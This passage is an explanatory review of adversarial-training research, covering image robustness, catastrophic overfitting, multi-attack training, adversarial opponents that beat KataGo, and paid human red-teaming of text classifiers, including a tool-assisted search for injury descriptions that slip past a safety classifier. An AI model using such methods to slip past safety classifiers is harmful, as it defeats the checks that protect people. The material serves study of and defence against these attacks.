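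Normal images have no memorisation feature, so a smaller robust weight only shrinks their scores, which by itself would not change any prediction. Their accuracy falls only because the model also adds a constant to the score, which the proof holds fixed as the weight shrinks. Because the proof depends on this technical choice, the experiments are better evidence for the account than the theorem is.

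One study compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on those images was 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were not. In contrast, the network classified many easy images correctly under attack even when it had never trained on them. The 0% is partly due to selection, because the hardest images were chosen from those that networks tend to get wrong. But the 100% shows that the network can fit these images even though the other 45,000 don't help.

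Another experiment gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 46.07% with the original labels, 45.67% with random labels and 48.81% without the images. The original labels therefore added almost nothing to robust accuracy, but random labels lowered clean accuracy from 86.82% to 82.31%.

The timing is also consistent with hard images causing robust overfitting. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test set, while accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed. This does not rule out other causes, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that tries to prevent overfitting to low-loss images instead.

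### Softening the labels

Removing images discards whatever is useful in them and requires a cut-off that varies with the dataset and budget. Lee and colleagues therefore propose difficulty proportional label smoothing, or DPLS, which keeps every image but asks for less certainty on hard ones. If $s$ is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the target probability for its labelled class is

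$$1 - (1-\lambda)s,$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 1, an image of middling difficulty gets 0.75 and the hardest gets 0.5. The network no longer has to become certain about a label that it can fit only by memorising the image.

| Treatment on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
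| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Soften all labels equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| Give hard images less weight | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| Soften labels by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Softening every label equally, by about the same average amount as DPLS, had almost no effect, so it matters which labels the developer softens. Giving hard images less weight, the opposite of GAIRAT's approach, also helped, though it lowered clean accuracy by a point. DPLS gained 1.1 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 with PGD training on CIFAR-100. On SVHN it raised accuracy by almost 24 points under ordinary PGD but by only 6.8 under the stronger attack. The researchers acknowledge that the PGD gain looks like a result of gradient masking.

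### Weaker attacks on hard images

A developer can also vary the strength of the attack on each training image. Friendly adversarial training uses fewer attack steps on easily attacked images, so that they are not pushed deep into the wrong class. In a comparison that Li and Spratling (2023) compiled for *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, it had higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (87.97% against 85.90%) but considerably lower accuracy under AutoAttack (47.48% against 53.42%).

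Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, also attack robust images harder. They set the budget for each image to

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, e^{\alpha m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the probability margin on the unaltered image. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, for example, an image with a margin of 0.8 gets a budget of 11.9/255, and a misclassified one with a margin of −0.4 gets 6.5/255. They argue that a standard attack already raises the loss a lot on vulnerable images but barely affects robust ones, which therefore need larger changes to be useful. They report better results than ordinary adversarial training under strong attacks too.

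Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, tested more directly what different images contribute. They kept a running average of the probability that the network gave to each image's correct class under attack. They call the images with low averages accuracy-crucial and those with high averages robustness-crucial. TRADES has separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness, so they could change the weight of either term for the lowest or highest 30% of images:

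- More weight on accuracy for the accuracy-crucial images raised clean accuracy but made robust overfitting worse. Less weight had the opposite effects.
- Changing the accuracy weight for the robustness-crucial images made little difference.
- Less weight on robustness for the accuracy-crucial images gained more clean accuracy, and lost less robustness, than the same kind of change for the robustness-crucial ones.
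- More weight on robustness paid off better for the robustness-crucial images.

The last comparison is rough because the researchers tripled the weight for one group and raised it by only a third for the other. Still, the results agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that hard images help clean accuracy but pressing the network to fit them harms robustness. Ge and colleagues therefore make the robustness weight rise with an image's average. This improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, though they measured it with PGD rather than AutoAttack. They used AutoAttack for methods that train with a one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the change raised one such method's robust accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58% and lowered another's from 38.94% to 37.27%, while preventing a sudden collapse to zero later in training.

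### Stronger smoothing for vulnerable images

In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (2025), Li and Spratling recommend the opposite. They measured an image's vulnerability by how much an attack raises its loss, and found that vulnerability becomes more uneven across images as adversarial training continues. The most vulnerable tenth of the training images grew more vulnerable, while about half of all images withstood changes twice as large as the budget in the direction the attack found. They call this a robust shortcut because training lowers the total loss by improving some images at the expense of others.

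Their method, ISEAT, penalises the network when its scores change under small perturbations of both the image and the network's parameters. The penalty is weighted towards the most vulnerable images, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in a batch of four. On CIFAR-10, ISEAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.42% to 56.54% without reducing clean accuracy.

Very little of that gain comes from favouring vulnerable images. In a separate test, the same penalty reached 56.20% with equal weights and 56.46% with unequal weights, a difference close to the variation between runs. Li and Spratling also found that a stronger penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of images made vulnerability more even and improved robustness on test images. But they did not try the stronger penalty on other images for comparison, so the result does not show that unevenness causes overfitting.

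ISEAT also conflicts less with the memorisation account than it first seems to. Its extra penalty does not use the label, so it encourages stable scores rather than greater certainty about a class that may be wrong. Vulnerability, as ISEAT measures it, also differs from difficulty. If an attack raises one image's loss from 3.0 to 3.2 and another's from 0.3 to 1.8, the first image is harder, but the second is more vulnerable because its loss rises more.

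### Why selective training can still work

Ye and colleagues improved robust accuracy by attacking only low-margin images, while other experiments found that hard images made training worse. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in which images they count as hard, how they treat the other images and when they rank the images.

| Experiment | Which images count as hard | When it ranks them | What happens to the others |
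|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | those near the boundary, on either side | every batch | stay, unaltered |
| Losch and colleagues | those with high average entropy | before training | stay, unaltered |
| Lee and colleagues, removal | those the network often got wrong | after 90 passes | stay, attacked |
| Lee and colleagues, hardest only | those the network often got wrong | before training on the subset | removed |
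| Ge and colleagues | those with a low average probability under attack | every pass | stay, attacked |

Differences in how the papers measure hardness probably explain much of their disagreement. The network may need only a small correction to classify an image close to the boundary, the kind that Ye and colleagues attacked, but it probably has to memorise an image that it has misclassified for most of 90 training passes. Hua and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits supports this distinction, because attacks on boundary images were essential but attacks on already misclassified images were not.

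Keeping the other images in training helps preserve clean accuracy, but it does not guarantee robustness. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the hardest 10% of images at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was zero even though the other 90% stayed in training unaltered. Those images could not make the network robust because training included no attacked versions of them. Attacking a larger selection, such as the hardest half, includes many ordinary images, which can help the network learn to resist attacks.

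An up-to-date ranking lets the search drop images the network has learned to handle, but it gives less protection against bad examples, because a mislabelled image can stay near the top of a loss ranking until the network memorises it. The exact timing of the difficulty measurement may not matter much for finding such images. DPLS reached 53.34% robust accuracy when Lee and colleagues measured difficulty over 10 passes, 54.05% over 50 and 54.03% over 90.

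None of these studies varies the measure, the treatment of the other images and the timing one at a time. Their rankings also rely on the network's own behaviour, which cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from an ambiguous or unusual one. People would have to recheck the hardest images to tell which are mislabelled, and the developer could then compare correcting their labels with removing the images.

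## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

A network can overfit to the attack it trains against, just as it can memorise individual images. It may resist one method of searching for damaging changes but fail when a better method searches the same range of changes. It may resist small changes to every pixel but not rotations or large changes to a few pixels. A system that plays against an opponent may learn to beat one strategy but lose to a variation of it.

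### Resisting one search procedure

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation attacks each image with one step of the fast gradient sign method, so each batch takes only two gradient computations. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe how this training can suddenly fail. Within a couple of passes through the data, accuracy against the multi-step attack PGD drops to 0%, even on training images, while the network gets better at resisting the one-step attack. They call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, which is gradual and affects only test images.

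Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed in this way. It classified 78% of unaltered images correctly and 73% under the one-step attack, but none under PGD or AutoAttack. A network that had not collapsed after the same kind of training scored lower under the one-step attack, at 33.5%, but still classified 27.5% correctly under PGD and 26% under AutoAttack.

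Gomes found that in such networks the loss along the gradient direction rises sharply close to the image and then falls again. Suppose changes of 2/255 to 5/255 in that direction cause an error but a change of 8/255 does not. A single step of 8/255 misses the errors, while PGD with steps of 2/255 finds one. Training produces this form of gradient masking.

Wong and colleagues showed how much the starting point and step size matter. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

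| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

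Training with a random start and a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD, but robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower. To know when to stop training, a developer can run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each pass through the data and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues suggest that one-step attacks lack variety. A step from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly the budget or not at all, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the attack tended to find errors using those intermediate changes.

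*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this explanation by running PGD training with every change extended to the full budget. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on smaller changes is not essential. The paper instead proposes that a random start helps because it shortens the total change, and the one-step attack's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances.

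Starting from a uniformly random point, a step equal to the budget gives a change about 82% as long as the maximum, and a step of 1.25 times the budget gives 89%. A step of twice the budget always takes every value to its limit, so the change has the maximum length. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training worked with the first two step sizes and collapsed with the last.

A random start may only postpone the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that running PGD training for a few batches after each collapse restored robustness, even without random starts.

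Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute the collapse to very small gradients. The one-step attack uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a shift from 0.0001 to −0.0001 reverses the change to that pixel. They argue that many such reversals cause a large, sudden update to the network, and they observed a jump in its parameters in the same pass as the collapse. Their method, ZeroGrad, drops the smallest 35% of gradient values on CIFAR-10 and the smallest 45% on CIFAR-100. A variant, MultiGrad, drops values whose sign differs between three random starts. They compared both with GradAlign, which penalises gradients that vary too much around an image.

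| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy | CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 1.25 times the budget, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 24.52% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% |
| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 26.72% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 26.79% |

Training collapsed on CIFAR-100 with the setting that Wong and colleagues found best on CIFAR-10. Reducing the step size to match the perturbation budget prevented the collapse and gave 23.78%.

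These results don't settle why ZeroGrad works, because it also shortens the change. On CIFAR-100, its changes are about 84% of the maximum length. That is close to the 82% at which training did not collapse and below the 89% at which it did, so length alone could be the reason.

Two-step PGD outperformed every one-step remedy on both datasets. It needs three gradient computations per batch instead of two, while GradAlign takes two to three times as long as plain one-step training. At this budget, adding a second attack step is therefore simpler than repairing one-step training. The gap can widen as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% for one-step training with a random start and 30.65% for ten-step PGD.

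A network trained against a many-step attack can still fail against a different attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network with 50-step PGD under an $\ell_1$ constraint, which caps the total size of the changes to pixel values. The network was 69.1% accurate under that attack but 8.4% accurate under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients.

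### When two kinds of change conflict

Even a perfect search for a classifier's weakest inputs covers only the kinds of change included in it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another.

The proof uses two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. For class +1, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the label.

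An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature enough to reverse its average, but can't flip the strong one. This attack therefore defeats a classifier that uses only the weak features, but not one that uses only the strong feature. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, the attacker can flip the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak ones by no more than 2, so the classifier that uses only the strong feature fails and the other resists.

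Combining the features doesn't help. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an example from class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the $\ell_1$ attack, an example from class −1 has the same distribution of features. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations with shifts. They caution that such simple data need not resemble real images. On CIFAR-10, they measured a much smaller conflict, with changes limited to 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and about 7.8 under $\ell_1$. They trained some networks on one kind of attack. For others, they attacked each image both ways and trained either on both results or only on the one with the higher loss.

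| Training | Clean | Under $\ell_\infty$ | Under $\ell_1$ | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both results | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Higher loss only | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

In the last column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could reach at most 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores. Broadening the training attack was clearly worthwhile here, because the best joint network scored 44.7 points higher than the network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, though it fell 5.1 points short of that maximum.

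Training on two kinds of attack separately did not fully protect against mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh split the attack budget between changing pixels and rotating and shifting the image. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks separately scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

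### Better ways to combine attacks

Attacking an image separately under each norm can miss damaging changes that a joint search would find. Maini and colleagues therefore proposed multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, it tries one move under each norm from the current altered image and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. They trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 under $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 under $\ell_2$ and 12 under $\ell_1$, and tested against a large set of attacks, most of them run with ten restarts.

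| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Highest loss of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

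The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks also resists $\ell_2$ attacks fairly well, but not $\ell_1$ attacks, so how much protection carries over depends on the type of new attack.

On CIFAR-10, training on just the attack with the highest loss did worse than training on all three, even though it might seem the right choice against an attacker who picks the most damaging change. On MNIST it did better, reaching 42.1% compared with 34.9% for training on all three, but MSD reached 58.4%. The simpler methods were also sensitive to their settings on MNIST. Training on the highest loss exceeded 40% in a tenth of the configurations Maini and colleagues tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

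### Attacks left out of training

Maini and colleagues ran a small held-out test, removing $\ell_2$ attacks from MSD training on MNIST. Accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD fell by only 2 points. But this was an easy test, because the $\ell_2$ norm lies between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ in how much it lets an attacker concentrate changes on a few pixels.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses held-out attacks that look much less like the training attacks. Four were new: fog, snow, changes to the frequencies in a compressed JPEG image, and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The other two were elastic warping and $\ell_1$ changes. Each attack searches for its most damaging version. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes to mislead the network.

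To make the attacks comparable, Kang and colleagues add up a network's accuracy at six strengths of an attack, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack reach at each strength, and multiply by 100. A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy achieved by training on that attack, not 50% accuracy. The held-out score below is the average over the six attacks, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

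| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on trained attack | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | none | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2400/255 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, budgets 16/255 and 4800/255 | 68.4% | 81.5 and 87.9 | 50.9 |

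Training on pixel attacks helped against some attacks of a very different kind. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks improved the scores for elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, but not for fog. However, raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score on the attack used in training by 17 points and lowered the score on held-out attacks by almost 5. A developer who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would therefore have chosen the network that was worse against new attacks.

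Training jointly on two attacks took twice as much computation as $\ell_2$ training but raised the best held-out score by only 0.2. Specialised training gives scores above 80 on each attack, so a large gap remains.

Broad augmentation also gave some protection. AugMix raised a standard network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Adversarial training improved robustness far more but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the AugMix networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and Kang and colleagues did not match the amount of computation.

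A revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* expands the collection to nineteen attacks outside the usual Lp norms. This makes it harder for a network to do well by resisting only one or two familiar kinds of change.

### Multi-attack robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended joint training to many more attacks, but training on some attacks can still reduce robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examines 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes. Training on norm-limited pixel attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change an image in more natural ways, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to pixel attacks. Whether adding more types of attack makes a network more robust therefore depends on which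 attacks are chosen.

Some methods still improve robustness to attacks under a fixed set of norms. *S2O* (2026) reports the best results so far against the combination of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, at two sets of budgets. It takes an existing method for training on several norms and adds a regularisation term based on statistics of the network's parameters.

Broader assessments are less encouraging. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's most important gap. It cites Dai and colleagues' evaluation of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths each, in which accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack. Attackers can push accuracy below chance because they actively look for errors, and an undefended network often scores 0%. A single success among the 180 combinations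 of attack and strength is also enough to count an image as wrong. Still, high average scores can clearly hide severe weaknesses. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) likewise concludes that the gains from training on several threats, changing the training objective or using larger models remain limited.

### An opponent who adapts

Image attacks usually come from a list written by researchers, while Go allows tests against opponents that learn new strategies. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. KataGo chooses moves and is not a classifier, so its results don't measure robust accuracy on images, but they show what can happen when training repeatedly targets the weaknesses that a search finds.

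Researchers had earlier trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although the opponent loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges how safe these cyclic groups are. Human players can easily learn to defend against this by capturing the inner group first.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained cyclic groups.
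- The researchers alternated between training an opponent and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest opponent and the rest were against itself.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

After each defence, Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents against the final system. These opponents could run the defended network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The defender's strength depends on its search effort, which they measure in visits per move. They estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

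| Defence | Defender's visits | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training computation, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | 91% | 9% |
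| Nine rounds of retraining | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer trained for a relatively short time and the opponent's total computation includes earlier training against the original KataGo. Adapting the opponent took less computation than training the transformer.

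After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier opponents it had trained against. Every opponent in those rounds exploited some kind of cyclic group, though the groups differed in size, position or the stones inside them. These differences hardly change how a human would defend, but KataGo evidently did not learn the general rule.

One new opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo by exploiting a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rules prevented KataGo from recapturing.

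Retraining made some attacks harder. After nine rounds of it, one opponent won 81% of games against the system at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attack had won 97% against the undefended system at 4,096 visits. But the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the retrained version at 4,096 visits, so retraining had weakened ordinary play.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, and they suggest developing methods that find varied attacks with less computation. The defences they tested failed, but their experiments don't show whether training on a much broader collection would succeed.

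### When attacks share a cause

Training on known attacks should protect against new ones that exploit the same weakness. The image experiments partly support this. Training on $\ell_2$ changes improved robustness to elastic warping and snow, and MSD lost little when it left out $\ell_2$ attacks. Losch and colleagues also found that attacking only cats during training protected other classes.

The Go results show why training on known attacks may not protect against new ones, even when they share a cause. The common cause of the cyclic attacks is obvious to a human, but KataGo still handled their variations as separate problems. Protection depends on whether training changes the part of the network that makes all the attacks possible. A developer can't establish that by inspecting the attacks alone, and has to test the network on new ones.

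### How to test for it

A convincing experiment would compare concentrated and broad training as follows:

1. Sort the attacks into families, such as pixel changes, geometric changes and weather. Keep at least one whole family out of both training and the choice of settings.
2. Train one network on attacks from the remaining families and another with broad augmentation. Give both the same data, network design and total computation, including the computation spent on finding attacks.
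3. Freeze both networks and run every held-out attack afresh on each. Use several strengths, several random restarts and at least one attack that needs no gradients.
4. Report accuracy for each family and for the worst attack on each image. Repeat the whole experiment from several random starting points.

Holding out a whole family of attacks prevents a small variation of a training attack from being counted as new. The broad augmentations should not imitate the held-out family, because overlap with the test can inflate their results too.

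The Go experiments show why the test should include new attacks. After the first defence, KataGo never lost to the original cyclic opponent, but retrained opponents beat it most of the time. For a system that faces adaptive opponents, evaluators should also report how much computation a successful new attack takes, since a defence can be useful if it greatly increases that amount.

Restarting an attack can change the result substantially. If one run has a 5% chance of finding an error on an image, ten independent runs have a 40% chance. Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across their models. Testing at several strengths also matters, because Kang and colleagues' $\ell_2$-trained network seemed to resist weak elastic warping but not stronger warping.

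Repeating a training run shows how much the result depends on chance. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ran training ten times with an older version of the one-step attack. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a single run could have looked like either a success or a complete failure. With their own version of the attack, robust accuracy averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

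Equal computation is the hardest condition to meet. Ten-step PGD uses about eleven times as much computation per image as ordinary training, so a fair comparison should give the broad method a larger network, more varied data or more training passes. Kang and colleagues' comparison with AugMix did not do this, so it doesn't show whether the extra computation for adversarial training would protect better against unfamiliar attacks than the same amount of computation used on broader data.

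## Does hunting for errors improve text classifiers?

For text, researchers can compare targeted and ordinary training data directly by paying one group of people to write examples that expose a model's errors and another to write the same number without looking for errors. Which set trains the better model has depended on whether the model changes during the search and on how closely the test data resembles the training data.

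### A search without a numerical budget

An attack on a photograph can change every pixel by 8/255 without changing what the picture shows, but text has no comparable scale. Changing one word turns the harmless "the arrow missed him" into "the arrow hit him," which describes an injury, while a complete rewrite can keep the original meaning. Limiting the number of changed words therefore doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct. PGD also doesn't carry over directly, because it takes small continuous steps and words are discrete.

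Text classifier research usually replaces a budget with the rule that a new example counts only if its label is still correct. People or language models write the candidates, and then someone has to check them. Careless checking is especially harmful here because a mislabelled example can look like a successful attack.

### One round of trying to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of models that answer a question by marking words in a passage, rather than by choosing from a few fixed classes.

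The study involved 984 paid workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to test them on. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. Writers earned $0.75 per passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay by fooling it with all five.

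The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. One contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT. Another contained a random sample of that group's questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions from the group without a model. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets. The table gives the share of questions that RoBERTa, a third language model, answered exactly right after training on each set.

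| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| Average of 12 other datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Training on successful attacks helped on questions that other people had written to fool a model, but training on ordinary questions gave better results on 11 of the 12 other datasets. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected its questions adversarially.

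The middle column separates the effect of trying to fool the model from the effect of succeeding. On the adversarial tests, training on randomly chosen attempts gave nearly all the benefit of training on successful ones. On the 12 other datasets, random attempts lowered scores by 1.3 points compared with ordinary questions, while successful attempts lowered them by 5.9. Most of the 5.9-point drop therefore came from keeping only the successes.

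Mixing in other data didn't solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the successful attacks lowered the average to 42.2%, while adding the random attempts raised it to 47.0% and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7%.

One likely reason is that the writers learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. Among the 1,130 questions set aside from each collection, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT. Wrong answers may also have contributed, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and errors would be concentrated among the questions that seemed to fool BERT.

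### Twenty rounds with a changing model

BERT stayed the same throughout that study, so the same tricks kept working. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens when the model learns from each batch of attacks before facing the next. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages so that it could improve quickly.

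One group of workers wrote statements with no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 statements. At least three other workers labelled every statement, and the researchers discarded statements whose labels didn't clearly agree. They then tested the trained models on about 980 statements that experts had written about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

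After the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the highest accuracy. That accuracy then levelled off, and by round 20 data from the changing model gave clearly better results. The model trained on it reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. Data from the fixed model gave an accuracy between the two. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

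| Property | No model | Fixed model | Changing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements left after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Labels guessed correctly without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

All rows except the first use samples of equal size. The statements written against the changing model were the most varied, while those written against the fixed model were slightly less varied than ordinary ones. Old tricks stop working when the model is updated, which gives writers a reason to look for new ones. The statements written against the changing model also grew more complex from round to round, while those of the other two groups did not. Both adversarial methods produced statements with fewer clues that reveal the label without the passage,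 so reducing those clues doesn't require updating the model.

Part of the advantage was specific to the model under attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different language model, on the same three collections, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data collected against the changing model. This was a 16% reduction in errors, compared with 26% for the model under attack. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so they are a poor choice for a small collection.

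Repeated rounds did not help far outside the training data. On two established tests with other passages, all three models did about as well as each other and the model they started from. The study's findings are therefore closer to those of Kaushik and colleagues than its main results suggest. Many rounds gave better coverage of the ten passages, but neither study found that hunting for errors taught a more general skill.

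### Searching for missed injuries

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier that would almost never miss a particular kind of failure. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

They started with 166,210 labelled examples and then added adversarial ones in three stages:

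- People wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would accept.
- A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that the classifier had accepted.
- People wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score.

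The highlighting used gradients, as image attacks do, but to guide a person's search for errors. At each stage, the researchers replaced some ordinary examples with an equal number of adversarial ones, so the final classifier had no more training data than the first.

| Method of attack | Average time to find a failure, first classifier | Average time to find a failure, final classifier |
|---|---|---|
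| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

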